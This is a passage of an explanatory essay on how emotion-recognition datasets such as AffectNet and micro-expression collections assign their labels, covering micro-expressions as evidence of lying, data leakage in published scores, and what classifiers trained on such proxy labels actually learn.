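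The annotators had eleven possible answers: neutral, Ekman's six emotions, contempt, "none", "uncertain" and "non-face". Their labels often differed from the emotion used as the search term. When the search was for fear, annotators labelled only 4% of the images as fear and 29% as happy. Mollahosseini and colleagues suspect that this is because people prefer to publish happy pictures. It is also possible that the search words described something other than the face, or that some frightened people did not make the expected expression. We cannot tell from the labels which of these explanations is right.

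Most images had only one annotator, but two people labelled 36,000 of them without knowing the search term or each other's answers. They agreed on 60.7%. The table shows how often the second person gave the same answer as the first, and the most common alternative.

| First annotator's answer | Second gave the same answer | Most common other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 79.6% | Neutral (6.3%) |
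| Sad | 69.7% | Neutral (11.8%) |
| Disgust | 67.6% | Anger (13.1%) |
| Contempt | 66.9% | Neutral (10.2%) |
| Surprise | 66.5% | Fear (14.0%) |
| Anger | 62.3% | Neutral (8.1%) |
| Fear | 61.1% | Surprise (15.3%) |
| Neutral | 50.8% | None (11.1%) |
| None | 9.6% | Neutral (22.6%) |

The "none" answer was for faces that looked, for example, bored, tired, confused or focused, so it was the right answer for the woman with the crossword if the annotator recognised that she was concentrating. Annotators gave it to about one in ten of the images they accepted as faces, but they rarely agreed on it. When one annotator chose "none", the other chose "anger" 17% of the time, more often than "none".

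Mollahosseini and colleagues then trained their classifier on eight categories, leaving out "none" and "uncertain". The classifier therefore had to assign one of the eight to every face, although annotators had been able to say that none of them fitted.

The researchers used the images labelled by two annotators as the test set, so they had to resolve disagreements. If one of the two labels matched the search term, they used that label. Otherwise they picked one at random. Their figures imply that they used the search term to decide about 12% of the 36,000 images and picked at random for about 28%. Using the search term is defensible, since it is some evidence about a picture, but it means that the person who wrote the caption could determine the label when the annotators disagreed.

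Later researchers can narrow the categories further when they combine datasets. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, list 28 datasets under the same seven headings. They needed common categories to compare the datasets, so they merged "annoyed" and "grumpy" into anger, and "amusement" into happiness. A model trained on the merged data cannot learn the difference between grumpiness and anger.

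### Attempts to loosen the scheme

AffectNet's annotators also rated each face for arousal and for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it seemed. These ratings do not depend on a list of basic emotions, so researchers could in principle use them to check the categories.

In practice, the annotation software linked the emotion categories to the valence and arousal scores by setting an expected region for each category. For example, a "happy" face was supposed to have a valence above 0 and an arousal between −0.2 and 0.5, on scales from −1 to 1. If an annotator chose a point outside the region, the software showed a warning and flagged the image for review. The researchers added the warning to catch mistakes, and annotators could overrule it if they were confident, but it put some pressure on them to make the two kinds of label agree.

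This makes the agreement figures harder to interpret. Two annotators' valence ratings correlated at 0.82 across all double-labelled images, and at 0.95 when they had chosen the same category. Some of that increase is expected, because two people who both see happiness in a face should both rate it as pleasant. The software's regions may account for some of the rest.

Other researchers have allowed more than one emotion per face. EmotioNet, a collection of a million web images, has 23 emotion categories, including compounds. For instance, Mollahosseini and colleagues note that a face with action units 1, 2, 12 and 25 counts as "happily surprised". Text datasets such as GoEmotions let annotators select several emotions per example. These schemes drop the assumption that people express one emotion at a time, but a compound such as "happily surprised" still combines two basic emotions.

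The 2026 relabelling of AffectNet in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* replaces each label with a set of shares, such as 60% anger and 30% disgust. To calculate the shares, the researchers used a 1977 study that gave typical values for 151 emotion words on three scales: valence, arousal and dominance (roughly, how much in control somebody is). AffectNet has no dominance ratings, so they estimated dominance from the other two. For each emotion $k$, they then calculated a likelihood $L_k$, which measures how well the face's three numbers fit that emotion's typical values. Dividing by the total gives the share:

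$$p_k = \frac{L_k}{\sum_j L_j}$$

If anger fits a face twice as well as disgust does, and no other emotion fits at all, the face is labelled two-thirds anger and one-third disgust.

In the paper's equations, the shares depend only on the original valence and arousal ratings, so a scowl and a wrinkled nose with the same two ratings get identical shares. A mixed result mainly reflects how far the typical values of the emotion words overlap, rather than mixed feelings or disagreement among viewers.

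To compare their results with human judgements, the researchers had 22 people rate 126 of the images, using a slider for each of seven emotions. The average shares were similar to the calculated ones, but averages can match even when the shares for individual faces do not, and the sliders covered only the emotions already on the list. If the sliders added up to less than 1, the researchers counted the remainder as "neutral". A participant who saw only concentration in the crossword solver's face would have left every slider at zero, and the researchers would have recorded the face as completely neutral.

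A distribution over the basic categories therefore still encodes part of the theory. It allows blends, as the semantic-space view does, but treats anger and disgust as the ingredients of an expression, which constructionists dispute. The researchers also produced a version with 14 states, including "hopeful", "proud" and "fatigued". This version fits more faces but still has no label for concentration.

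### Asking people what they feel

An alternative is to ask the people in the pictures what they felt. Researchers who record heart rate, sweating and other bodily signals often do this, because observers cannot see most of these signals. In *Translating Emotions to Annotations*, Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 people about taking part in this kind of study. Each participant had watched eight virtual-reality videos while wearing sensors. After each video, they rated their feelings on picture-based scales of valence, arousal and dominance, and on a list of twenty emotion words.

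Many participants found it difficult to turn feelings into numbers. One said they could describe being excited but struggled to say how excited. Participants who felt fear and excitement together, as in a video of speed flying, had trouble recording this on the picture scales and found the word list better. But most noticed that the list included emotions they never felt during the experiment, such as hostility and guilt. Some said they could fill in the form without much thought because the same questions followed every video.

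Some participants also worked out what they ought to feel, reasoning, for example, that an earthquake is bad and so their rating should be negative. Others were confused by a quiet video of an abandoned building and wondered which emotion the researchers wanted. A self-report label produced this way is partly a judgement about the video, much like an elicitation label.

The sensor data leave the same doubt. Participants' valence and arousal ratings differed significantly between types of video, but their average skin conductance and a standard measure of heart-rate variability did not. With 37 participants and such simple measures, the researchers could easily have missed real bodily changes. Participants may also have sometimes rated the videos instead of their own feelings.

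## What do the labels of micro-expression datasets record?

People who rate their own feelings may misjudge them or prefer not to disclose them. Micro-expressions seem to avoid this problem, because many researchers believe that these brief, faint facial movements escape people's control and show what they are hiding. Builders of micro-expression datasets have to label feelings that the people on film were trying not to show, and the main datasets do this in very different ways.

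### Where the idea came from

In the 1960s, Ernest Haggard and Kenneth Isaacs noticed what they called "micromomentary expressions" in films of psychotherapy sessions. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*, quote their account, in which a patient's face sometimes changed from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or about an eighth to a fifth of a second. Haggard and Isaacs could not see these changes at normal speed. They compared the expressions with what the patient was saying and suggested that mismatches pointed to concealed thoughts and feelings.

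Ekman and Friesen took up the idea in 1969. Varanka, Li and colleagues recount in *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) that Ekman and Friesen examined a film of a seemingly happy psychiatric patient frame by frame and found a brief sign of anguish. The patient later admitted to thoughts of self-harm. This case doesn't show how often the same sign appears in patients who have no such thoughts.

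Ekman and Friesen also filmed nursing students. In one condition, a student watched a pleasant film and truthfully described her reactions to an interviewer. In the other, she watched amputations and severe burns while hiding her distress. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, report that untrained observers could not tell from the students' faces which were being honest. Ekman and Friesen responded that the observers had missed the micro-expressions, and reported that four experienced analysts had judged most of the recordings correctly. Patterson and his co-authors, who are critics of basic-emotion theory, object that the report did not describe the analysts' procedure or confirm that they were blind to the conditions. They also suggest that a student who wanted to look both caring and composed might make conflicting faces, which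 could explain any brief expressions the analysts saw without any emotion leaking out.

People who describe micro-expressions as involuntary signs of hidden emotion are making several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They claim that very brief facial movements occur, that people cannot control them, and that they show an emotion the person is concealing. Some also claim that observers can use these movements to catch liars.

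### Hidden emotions and lies

Brief facial movements certainly occur, though the number researchers find depends on the time limit they set. The traditional range was 1/25 to 1/5 of a second, but Matsumoto and Hwang point out that nobody had established it by measuring concealed expressions. Ordinary expressions usually last between about half a second and four seconds, so Matsumoto, Hwang and many others now count any expression lasting up to half a second as a micro-expression.

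It is harder to show that the movements are involuntary. In *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, Burgoon (2018) cites a mock-crime experiment in which liars could not completely stop their eyebrows or lip corners from moving, even when the experimenters told them to. So people lack full control of at least some movements. But a movement's duration is a poor guide to whether it was controlled, since people are often unaware of their longer expressions too. Matsumoto and Hwang consider it virtually impossible to tell whether a given brief expression was voluntary.

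The best-known test of whether hidden emotions leak out is Porter and ten Brinke's *Reading Between the Lies* (2008). Participants looked at disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral images and responded to each with a genuine or deceptive expression. The deceptive expressions involved faking an emotion, keeping a neutral face or covering one emotion with another. The researchers analysed 697 expressions frame by frame, at 30 frames per second. Every participant at least once showed an emotion that did not fit the expression they were supposed to be making, but these lapses usually lasted longer than a micro-expression is supposed to. Micro-expressions of the traditional length appeared in only 2% of expressions and 22% of participants, and never in the upper and lower face together.

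Micro-expressions have mostly performed poorly as a sign of lying. One study analysed 78 public pleas for the return of missing relatives, about half of them made by people who had killed the relative. Burgoon reports six micro-expressions among the deceptive pleaders and eight among the genuine ones. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups, but they suggest that an interviewer would seldom have a micro-expression to use as evidence.

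Training people to spot micro-expressions has not helped them detect lies either. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to Ekman's training, a bogus course or no training. Each person then judged five videos of people lying or telling the truth, and the trained group did no better than the others. Five judgements per person is not many, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. *Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* (2021) notes that few peer-reviewed studies have examined the training, despite its wide commercial use. In *Wizards of Lie Detection*, the Paul Ekman Group, which sells the training, accepts that lying has no "Pinocchio's nose" but still ranks micro-expressions among the most reliable signs of deception.

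Critics also point to American airports, where officers looked for suspicious behaviour, including micro-expressions. According to Burgoon, only 0.6% of their 61,000 referrals to law enforcement in 2011 and 2012 led to arrests. That is discouraging, but it is a poor test of micro-expressions in particular, because the officers' 92-item checklist, as Patterson and colleagues describe it, also included yawning, throat clearing and whistling.

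Matsumoto and Hwang obtained the main supporting result. They told 77 people either to steal a $100 cheque or only to look at it, and to convince interviewers of their innocence. Those who succeeded earned more money, while those who failed had to stay another hour to fill in a questionnaire. Each participant had a checkpoint interview of about two minutes before reaching the cheque. Two experts who did not know who was lying coded the participants' expressions during three questions that the would-be thieves had to answer with a lie.

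The table shows how many people made at least one negative expression of each duration. One truth-teller is missing from this analysis. I converted the published percentages into numbers of people.

| Duration | Liars (of 40) | Truth-tellers (of 36) | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 s | 1 | 0 | 48.7% |
| Up to 0.4 s | 12 | 0 | 63.2% |
| Up to 0.5 s | 19 | 3 | 68.4% |
| Up to 1 s | 33 | 10 | 77.6% |
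| 0.5 to 6 s | 33 | 14 | 72.3% |
| 1 to 6 s | 15 | 7 | 57.9% |

Micro-expressions of up to half a second carried some information about who was lying, since predictions based on them beat the 52.6% accuracy of calling everyone a liar. But longer expressions did at least as well. The best cut-off was one second, twice the usual limit for a micro-expression, and the researchers tried it only after seeing their main results. They urge strong caution until larger studies replicate the findings.

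The result would also be hard to use at a real checkpoint. Suppose 1% of travellers are lying and the rates for expressions of up to half a second apply there. Of 10,000 travellers, about 48 liars and 825 honest people would show a negative micro-expression, so only about one in eighteen people flagged would be a liar.

The study provides even less support for labels such as "disgust" and "anger". Each negative emotion was so rare that Matsumoto and Hwang had to combine anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness into one score. *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* (2021) measured one movement, the lip stretching that researchers associate with fear. Its median duration was 267 milliseconds when people lied and 400 milliseconds when they told the truth. That fits the idea that liars cut their expressions short, but the movement appeared in both kinds of clip, and most instances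 in the lying clips exceeded the traditional limit of 200 milliseconds.

### How the datasets assign emotions

Dataset builders usually collect micro-expressions by showing people emotional films and asking them to keep a straight face. The participants are hiding their reactions to a film, not lying to an interviewer, so even a model that predicted the labels perfectly would not be a lie detector. CAS(ME)³ is a partial exception, because it includes 165 clips from a staged interrogation.

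The table below compares five of the main datasets. It draws on Varanka and colleagues, on Merghani, Davison and Yap's *A Review on Facial Micro-Expressions Analysis* (2018), and on Matharaarachchi, Pasha and colleagues' *CMED* (2025), which introduces a more recent dataset.

| Dataset | Clips | Emotion categories | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 164 | Positive, negative, surprise | Self-report |
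| CASME II | 247 | Happiness, disgust, surprise, repression, others | A mixture of action units, self-report and the film's content |
| SAMM | 159 | None at first, later seven emotions | Action units in the first release |
| 4DME | 267 | Positive, negative, surprise, repression, others | Separate versions based on self-report, the film and action units |
| CAS(ME)³ | 860 in its main labelled part | Happiness, disgust, surprise, fear, anger, sadness, others | Separate versions based on self-report and action units |

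The last two rows are based on how Varanka and colleagues used the datasets in an experiment. But elsewhere in the paper, they state that the emotion labels of 4DME and CAS(ME)³ come from action units alone. The experiment is probably more reliable than that statement, because its results would make little sense if action units had determined every label.

*CASME II* shows how complicated a mixture can be. Yan, Li and colleagues (2014) first asked 20 people which emotions each film evoked, and treated any emotion chosen by at least a third of them as one of the film's main emotions. They then filmed 35 other people watching the films. About half of these had to keep a neutral face throughout, and the rest had to suppress an expression only when they noticed it. Two coders started with nearly 3,000 facial movements and removed those they considered unemotional, such as swallowing, and those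 that were too long or too faint, which left 247.

The coders next recorded the action units in each clip. The rules for naming the emotion were partly based on these units. For example, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip suggested disgust, as did lowered brows with tightened eyelids. Lowered lip corners or a raised chin suggested "repression", a label that does not specify which feeling was repressed. The researchers also considered what the participant reported and what was on the screen, but they do not describe a fixed way of weighing the three kinds of evidence.

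A participant might lower her brows and tighten her eyelids while watching a film of somebody eating a worm, then report that she was amused. Her face and the film suggest disgust, but her report does not. A later user who sees only the label "disgust" or "happiness" cannot tell which evidence the coders relied on. The coders labelled 102 of the 247 clips "others", a category for emotional movements that did not fit elsewhere.

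SAMM contains no reports from participants of what they felt during or after the experiment. The researchers used a questionnaire beforehand to choose films likely to affect each person, and offered £50 to whoever hid their emotions best. Tailoring the films may have produced stronger reactions than showing everyone the same ones. But if a film failed to evoke the emotion the researchers expected, there is no self-report to show it.

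### Predicting the labels from action units

Varanka and colleagues investigated how closely these labels follow the action units. They gave a classifier a list of the action units in each clip, with no video, and trained it to predict the emotion label. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines two kinds of error in each category and then averages over the categories:

$$F1_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

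Here $C$ is the number of categories, $TP_c$ is the number of clips correctly assigned to category $c$, $FP_c$ is the number wrongly assigned to it, and $FN_c$ is the number of clips in $c$ that the classifier assigned to another category. Rare categories count as much as common ones. The scores below are out of 100. An "objective class" is a category that depends only on which action units are present.

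| Dataset | Label | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAMM | Objective class | 99.2 |
| SAMM | Emotion | 96.1 |
| CASME II | Emotion, from mixed evidence | 87.2 |
| 4DME | Objective class | 100.0 |
| 4DME | Emotion of the film | 49.8 |
| 4DME | Self-report | 34.9 |
| CAS(ME)³ | Objective class | 100.0 |
| CAS(ME)³ | Self-report | 32.3 |

The classifier scored perfectly on the objective classes because researchers assign them by applying a rule to the action units, and the classifier recovered that rule. The CASME II score is high because action units also helped to decide those labels. A high score in this experiment therefore does not show that faces reveal emotions, since it can result from using action units both as the classifier's input and to assign the labels.

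The self-report scores are more informative because the action units did not define those labels. These scores are low even though Varanka and colleagues trained and scored the classifier on the same clips, which normally gives higher scores than testing on new data. The safest comparison is between the two CAS(ME)³ rows, which use the same dataset and action-unit codes and differ only in the label. Comparing across datasets is riskier because their action units and number of emotion categories differ. The difference between self-report and film emotion in 4DME is also hard to interpret without knowing how often each category occurs.

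A classifier that is given only the action units must assign the same label to every clip with the same action units. In CASME II, for example, 20 clips contain only action unit 14, a dimpling of the cheek. Fifteen are labeled "others", three "happiness" and two "repression". The classifier makes the fewest errors, five, if it labels all 20 "others".

In CAS(ME)³, clips showing action unit 4, the lowered brow of a scowl, carry seven different emotion labels, ranging from happiness to anger. Yan and colleagues had already noted that a frown may indicate disgust, anger, attention or tension. A woman's scowl at a crossword could indicate attention, for example, but CASME II has no category for attention.

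Basic-emotion researchers could reasonably reply that a lowered brow is only part of the expression they predict for anger. Suppression may leave only a fragment of that expression, and several emotions could share the fragment. But then the fragment would be a weak basis for naming the emotion, and most clips show little more than a fragment. Clips in CAS(ME)³ contain an average of 1.25 action units each.

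The low self-report scores show that a self-report label and an action-unit label for the same clip are not interchangeable. They do not show that faces carry no information about feelings, because the codes leave out how strong each movement was and how it unfolded, and participants may have misreported what they felt.

### Objective classes

*Objective Classes for Micro-Facial Expression Recognition* (Davison, Merghani and Yap, 2017) gives an example from CASME II of the same movement carrying conflicting emotion labels. Two participants lowered their brows in the same way, but the label was "disgust" for one and "others" for the other. The file names suggest that they were watching films of a dog being tortured and a pregnant woman being beaten. The earlier raters had mainly associated both films with anger, which is not one of the dataset's five main categories. One solution to such conflicts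 is to stop labelling emotions.

Davison and colleagues sorted the clips in CASME II and SAMM into seven numbered classes according to their action units. Class I, for instance, contains raised cheeks, raised lip corners or both, and class III contains lowered brows, alone or with certain other movements. Both conflicting clips belong in class III. In their best test, a program identified five of these classes in CASME II with 86.35% accuracy, compared with 63.41% for the original five emotion categories in Yan and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different methods, so the new classes do not account for the whole improvement.

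Consistent labels also make it easier to combine datasets. Varanka and colleagues trained a model on CASME II alone and then added clips from other datasets. Its score on CASME II rose from 50.6 to 53.3 with objective classes but fell from 44.6 to 43.7 with emotion labels. Varanka and colleagues suggest that the extra emotion labels added noise because each dataset assigned them differently. Two other datasets showed the same pattern, but in SAMM both scores rose.

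The labels are consistent in this way, but they no longer record emotion. The woman with the crossword belongs in class III whether she is angry, confused or concentrating, and a model that puts her there has correctly detected a movement. A user who translates "class III" back into "anger" reintroduces the inference that the classes were supposed to avoid. Davison and colleagues warn that the classes do not directly correspond to emotions.

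The classes still depend partly on emotion theory, though. Davison and colleagues grouped the movements using EMFACS, a version of FACS that links action units to emotions, and classes I to VI follow its links to happiness, surprise, anger, disgust, sadness and fear. Someone who rejected those links would have no obvious reason to group a wrinkled nose with a raised upper lip. The seventh class contains everything else, which is 84 of the 159 clips in SAMM.

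Varanka and colleagues go further and drop the classes. Their benchmark tests how well a model detects twelve action units in over 2,000 clips from six datasets. The best model averaged an F1 of only 40.5, against 17.8 for a program that always reports all twelve. That model scored 87.5 for the lowered brow but only 5.3 for the raised cheeks. Where the datasets reported agreement between the human coders, it was only about 0.7 to 0.85, so the labels contain errors too.

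### Scores inflated by test data

Some published scores are too high for a reason unrelated to what the labels mean. Researchers usually train a micro-expression model on everyone but one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person. The procedure is fair as long as developers do not use the left-out person's clips to make decisions about training.

A model goes through its training clips many times, and its performance fluctuates from one pass to the next. Varanka and colleagues found that the code for NMER, a model entered in a 2019 competition, tested the model after every pass on the person left out of training and kept the version that scored best. The competition had 442 clips of 68 people, or about six or seven each, so a version could easily do well on a particular person by luck. In real use, nobody would know in advance which version would be right.

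NMER's original score depended on data leakage, the use of test data in building a model. When Varanka and colleagues removed the leak, NMER's macro-F1 fell from 77.2 to 49.6. Two rival models scored 71.2 and 70.3 as entered, so the leak had moved NMER from last to first among the three. When Varanka and colleagues reran the rivals with the same leak, they scored 77.4 and 83.8.

The effects reached beyond one competition. Varanka and colleagues identified 22 articles that compared their results with NMER's, and eight articles whose public code probably had a leak. Researchers who tested their models properly would have looked unsuccessful beside these inflated scores.

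Fixing the leak gives a fairer estimate of how well a model predicts the labels, but it does not make the labels more valid. The competition merged SMIC's self-reports with CASME II's mixed labels and SAMM's labels under the headings "positive", "negative" and "surprise", so even a perfectly run test on this collection would leave it unclear what "negative" recorded.

### Datasets and models from 2025

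Some newer work still relies on the older assumptions. For CMED, a dataset of children's micro-expressions, Matharaarachchi and colleagues used video-call recordings of group activities at a psychotherapy centre. Two psychotherapists labelled the clips after taking four courses from Ekman's website to standardise their judgements. They gave each clip one of Ekman's six emotions or marked it as having no micro-expression. The dataset includes only clips on which the second labeller agreed with the first, either immediately or after reconsidering.

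Recording children in ordinary activities avoids an artificial laboratory setting, and using therapists makes sense for a tool meant to assist therapy. But the labels record which emotion two people with the same training saw. The children did not report their feelings, and nothing in the procedure shows that they were hiding any.

It is also doubtful that most of the clips show micro-expressions. The clips with emotion labels average 90.63 frames at 25 frames per second, or about 3.6 seconds, and the longest lasts over half a minute. Of these 5,486 clips, 4,855 are labeled "happiness" and only 19 are labeled "fear". Many may just show children smiling. A program that always answered "happiness" would match the label on 88% of these clips.

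Recent models can also benefit from the overlap between action units and emotion labels. *FaceSleuth* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes micro-expressions as involuntary movements that betray genuine emotions, and reports an accuracy of up to 95.1% on CASME II. Its model receives images of the face and a list of the action units present, taken from the dataset's annotations. In the paper's comparison, accuracy was 94.35% with this list and 89.52% without it.

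The gain is unsurprising, because human coders had used the same action units to help choose the labels. The images account for most of the model's performance, but the higher figure also depends on action-unit codes, which a new video would not come with. Somebody would first have to code the face by hand or add a program that detects action units.

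## What does a model trained on disputed labels learn?

A model with 95% accuracy on CASME II matched the dataset's labels for 95% of the clips. Whether it also recognised what the people in the clips felt depends on how the labels relate to feelings, which the training does not test.

### The target of training

Most classifiers give each label a probability, and engineers train them by reducing a penalty called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy. Suppose annotators call faces like the scowling woman's "anger" a share $q$ of the time, and the model gives that label a probability of $v$. Its average loss on such faces is

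$$L(v) = q\log\frac{1}{v} + (1-q)\log\frac{1}{1-v}$$

If $q$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.59 when the model outputs 0.6 and 0.93 when it outputs 0.99. It is lowest, at 0.50, when the model outputs 0.8. For other values of $q$, the loss is also lowest at $v = q$, because that is the only point where the slope of $L$ is zero.

A loss is called "proper" if the best possible model under it outputs P(label | input), the probability that an input carries the label. Real models only approximate this. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, but *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that logistic regression, a simple and common classifier, can produce misleading probabilities when its form does not suit the data. Large modern networks often do better, and many are well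 calibrated, which means that about 80% of the predictions they make with 80% confidence match the dataset's labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

### From labels to emotions

Somebody who wants to detect anger needs P(anger | input) instead. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish the thing people want to predict from the recorded proxy that a model learns to predict, and call the link between them a measurement model. For a face $x$, the link is

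$$P(\text{label}\mid x) = \alpha(x)\,P(\text{anger}\mid x) + \beta(x)\,\bigl[1 - P(\text{anger}\mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is the chance that an angry person with face $x$ gets the label "anger", and $\beta(x)$ is the chance that a person with the same face who is not angry gets it. If the labels are always right, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, so the probability that a face is labeled "anger" equals the probability that the person is angry. These two probabilities are also equal if missed cases and false alarms happen to balance for every face.

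*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) makes the weaker assumption that the error rates are the same for every input. If $\alpha$ were 0.9 and $\beta$ 0.1 for all faces, the model would learn $0.1 + 0.8\,P(\text{anger}\mid x)$. Its probabilities would be wrong, but it would still rank faces correctly by how likely they are to be angry, and anyone who knew the two error rates could correct the probabilities.

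This assumption might suit a medical test that sometimes fails at random, but it does not suit annotators who see only the face. They cannot treat two people with identical faces differently, so $\alpha(x)$ equals $\beta(x)$ and $P(\text{anger}\mid x)$ drops out of the equation, leaving only how often annotators call that face "anger".

Annotators' labels may still be a good guide to anger. If evolution shaped expression and recognition together, as many basic-emotion researchers think, people might label a face "anger" about as often as the person is angry. If constructionists are right, the labels may depend more on the concepts annotators have learned. The training data would look the same in both cases, so a model's success in predicting the labels cannot show which view is right.

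When label errors depend on the input, so do the model's errors. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proves this for linear regression. The residuals (the differences between the proxy labels and the predictions) are uncorrelated with the inputs, so any correlation between the inputs and the prediction errors must come from the gap between the proxy and the truth. For example, if annotators overestimate anger in people with naturally low brows, a model trained on their labels will tend to overestimate it too.

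*Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) describes a possible fix, collecting several imperfect indicators and treating the true outcome as their hidden common cause. The method requires further assumptions about how the indicators relate to one another. For emotion, critics such as Russell deny that there is even a common cause.

### A perfect scowl detector

Suppose that 300 people in a group of 1,000 are angry. Of these, 105 scowl, and so do 70 of the other 700. Annotators label every scowl "anger" and every other face "not anger".

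| | Scowling (label "anger") | Not scowling (label "not anger") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 105 | 195 | 300 |
| Not angry | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

These numbers are invented, but they are fairly favorable to the scowl as a sign of anger. They assume that 35% of angry people scowl, which equals the highest average for any emotion in the meta-analysis of 76 studies.

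A model that perfectly detects scowls matches all 1,000 labels, but it does much worse when measured against felt anger. Only 105 of the 175 people it labels angry feel angry, a precision of 60%. It finds 105 of the 300 angry people, a recall of 35%. Its overall accuracy is 73.5%, compared with 70% for a program that always answers "not angry".

This model's score is already perfect, so better engineering cannot raise it. Some of the 195 angry people who do not scowl might show their anger in another way, such as by raising their voices. A model that learned to recognise this would be better at detecting anger but would score lower, because these people are labelled "not anger".

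Suppose the engineers had instead used truthful self-reports from the same people. A model that could see only whether somebody was scowling would learn a 60% probability of anger for those who were, instead of 100%, and 24% (195 out of 825) for everyone else. If it had to choose one answer per person, it would still call only the scowling people angry, but its measured accuracy would be 73.5%. A model with more information could also learn from the other signs of anger.

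If only 50 of the 1,000 people were angry and the same proportions scowled, precision would fall to about 16%, while the score against the labels would stay at 100%.

Basic-emotion researchers can accept all of this, since they do not think every angry person scowls. They could argue that annotators would make fewer mistakes if they saw and heard the whole person. To test that, researchers would need evidence of anger that did not come from the annotators.

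### What each kind of label teaches

The annotators in this example followed a simple rule, but the argument also applies to other kinds of labels. For each kind, the table shows what an ideal model would estimate and what would have to be true for that estimate to equal the chance that a person is angry.

| Label | What an ideal model estimates | When this equals the chance of anger |
|---|---|---|
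| Action-unit rule | Whether the movements in the rule are present | All angry people make these movements and nobody else does |
| Perceived emotion | The chance that annotators choose "anger" | Annotators choose it as often as people with that face are angry |
| Elicitation | The chance that the instruction or film was the one for anger | It made everyone angry, and nothing else did |
| Self-report | The chance that the person reports anger | People recognise their anger and report it truthfully |

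The action-unit case is the clearest, because the classifier in the micro-expression experiment recovered the rule for objective classes almost perfectly.

For perceived-emotion labels, what a model learns also depends on how researchers merge the annotators' judgements. If 60% of annotators would call a face "anger", a model trained on single judgements should learn a probability of 60%. It should learn 68% if it is trained on majority votes of five independent annotators, and 85% with twenty-five. Majority voting makes the model more confident without adding information about the person's feelings. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that annotators' behaviour and the merging method can measurably change a text model's outputs. The researchers chose, for instance, to treat a missing annotation as missing data rather than as a vote against the emotion.

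The choice of annotators also matters. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, half the annotators shared the writer's age group, gender and racial group, and the other half differed in at least two of these. The first group's labels had an average F1 of 0.32 against the writers' own labels, and the second group's had 0.28. The difference is small, but models trained on different annotators' labels will learn to predict slightly different things.

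A model can predict elicitation labels better than people can. Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, trained image-recognition networks on posed faces from two databases, one Swedish and one Japanese. On new faces from the same database, the networks picked the right label 76% and 75% of the time, respectively, while people had scored 72% and 62% in earlier studies. The networks could learn how people in each database respond when asked for an expression, including habits that an ordinary viewer would not connect with the emotion.

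Posed collections also fix how often each emotion occurs. If everyone poses six emotions and a neutral face once each, one picture in seven is "angry", and a model trained on these pictures learns that frequency. In an office where people are seldom angry, it will label too many faces "angry" unless somebody corrects for the difference.

### Predicting self-reports

Self-reports come closest to felt emotion, but few datasets contain them, so engineers often train models on observers' judgements and hope they will also predict what people feel. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested this with speech in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on observers' ratings of podcast recordings and compared the predictions with speakers' self-ratings in two other collections. In MuSE, people gave unscripted monologues of about two minutes and rated their feelings straight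 afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and rated themselves later, while watching the recordings.

The ratings covered valence and activation (also called arousal). The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the results for their audio model.

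| Recordings and rating | Observers v. speakers | Model v. observers | Model v. speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The model predicted observers' ratings of activation in MuSE moderately well, but not the speakers' own. We would expect this if the model learned how excited people sound to others, because the observers' ratings did not agree with the speakers' either. Part of the difference may be due to observers rating short segments while speakers rated whole monologues. In IEMOCAP, the model did almost as well with self-reports as with observers' ratings, but the actors were watching themselves as an observer would, so their self-reports may partly be observers' ratings too.

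The models did better when people talked about things that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate the personal significance of each passage from 1 to 5. When they used the same model to predict self-reported valence in MuSE, agreement was near zero for the least significant passages and reached 0.8 for the most significant. This suggests that observers' labels may be a reasonable substitute for self-reports in some situations. However, the language model may have given its highest ratings to passages whose words made the feeling obvious. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but a simple correlation would not show whether the model rated both very happy and very unhappy passages as significant.

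*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* reports a similar gap in text. Participants in customer-service conversations labelled the emotions in their own messages, and their agreement with outside annotators averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha. For admiration, fear and relief, over 70% of the labels came from the participant alone. A model trained on the annotators' labels would learn that most of these messages contained no such emotion.

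### Posed and prototypical faces

If a model learns which faces people call "anger", it should do best on faces that fit the stereotype. Tests of FACET, a commercial program, are consistent with this. For each basic emotion, FACET estimates how likely an expert human coder is to see it in a face. Psychologists ran the program on 3,812 videos from 14 databases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the emotion named in the database.

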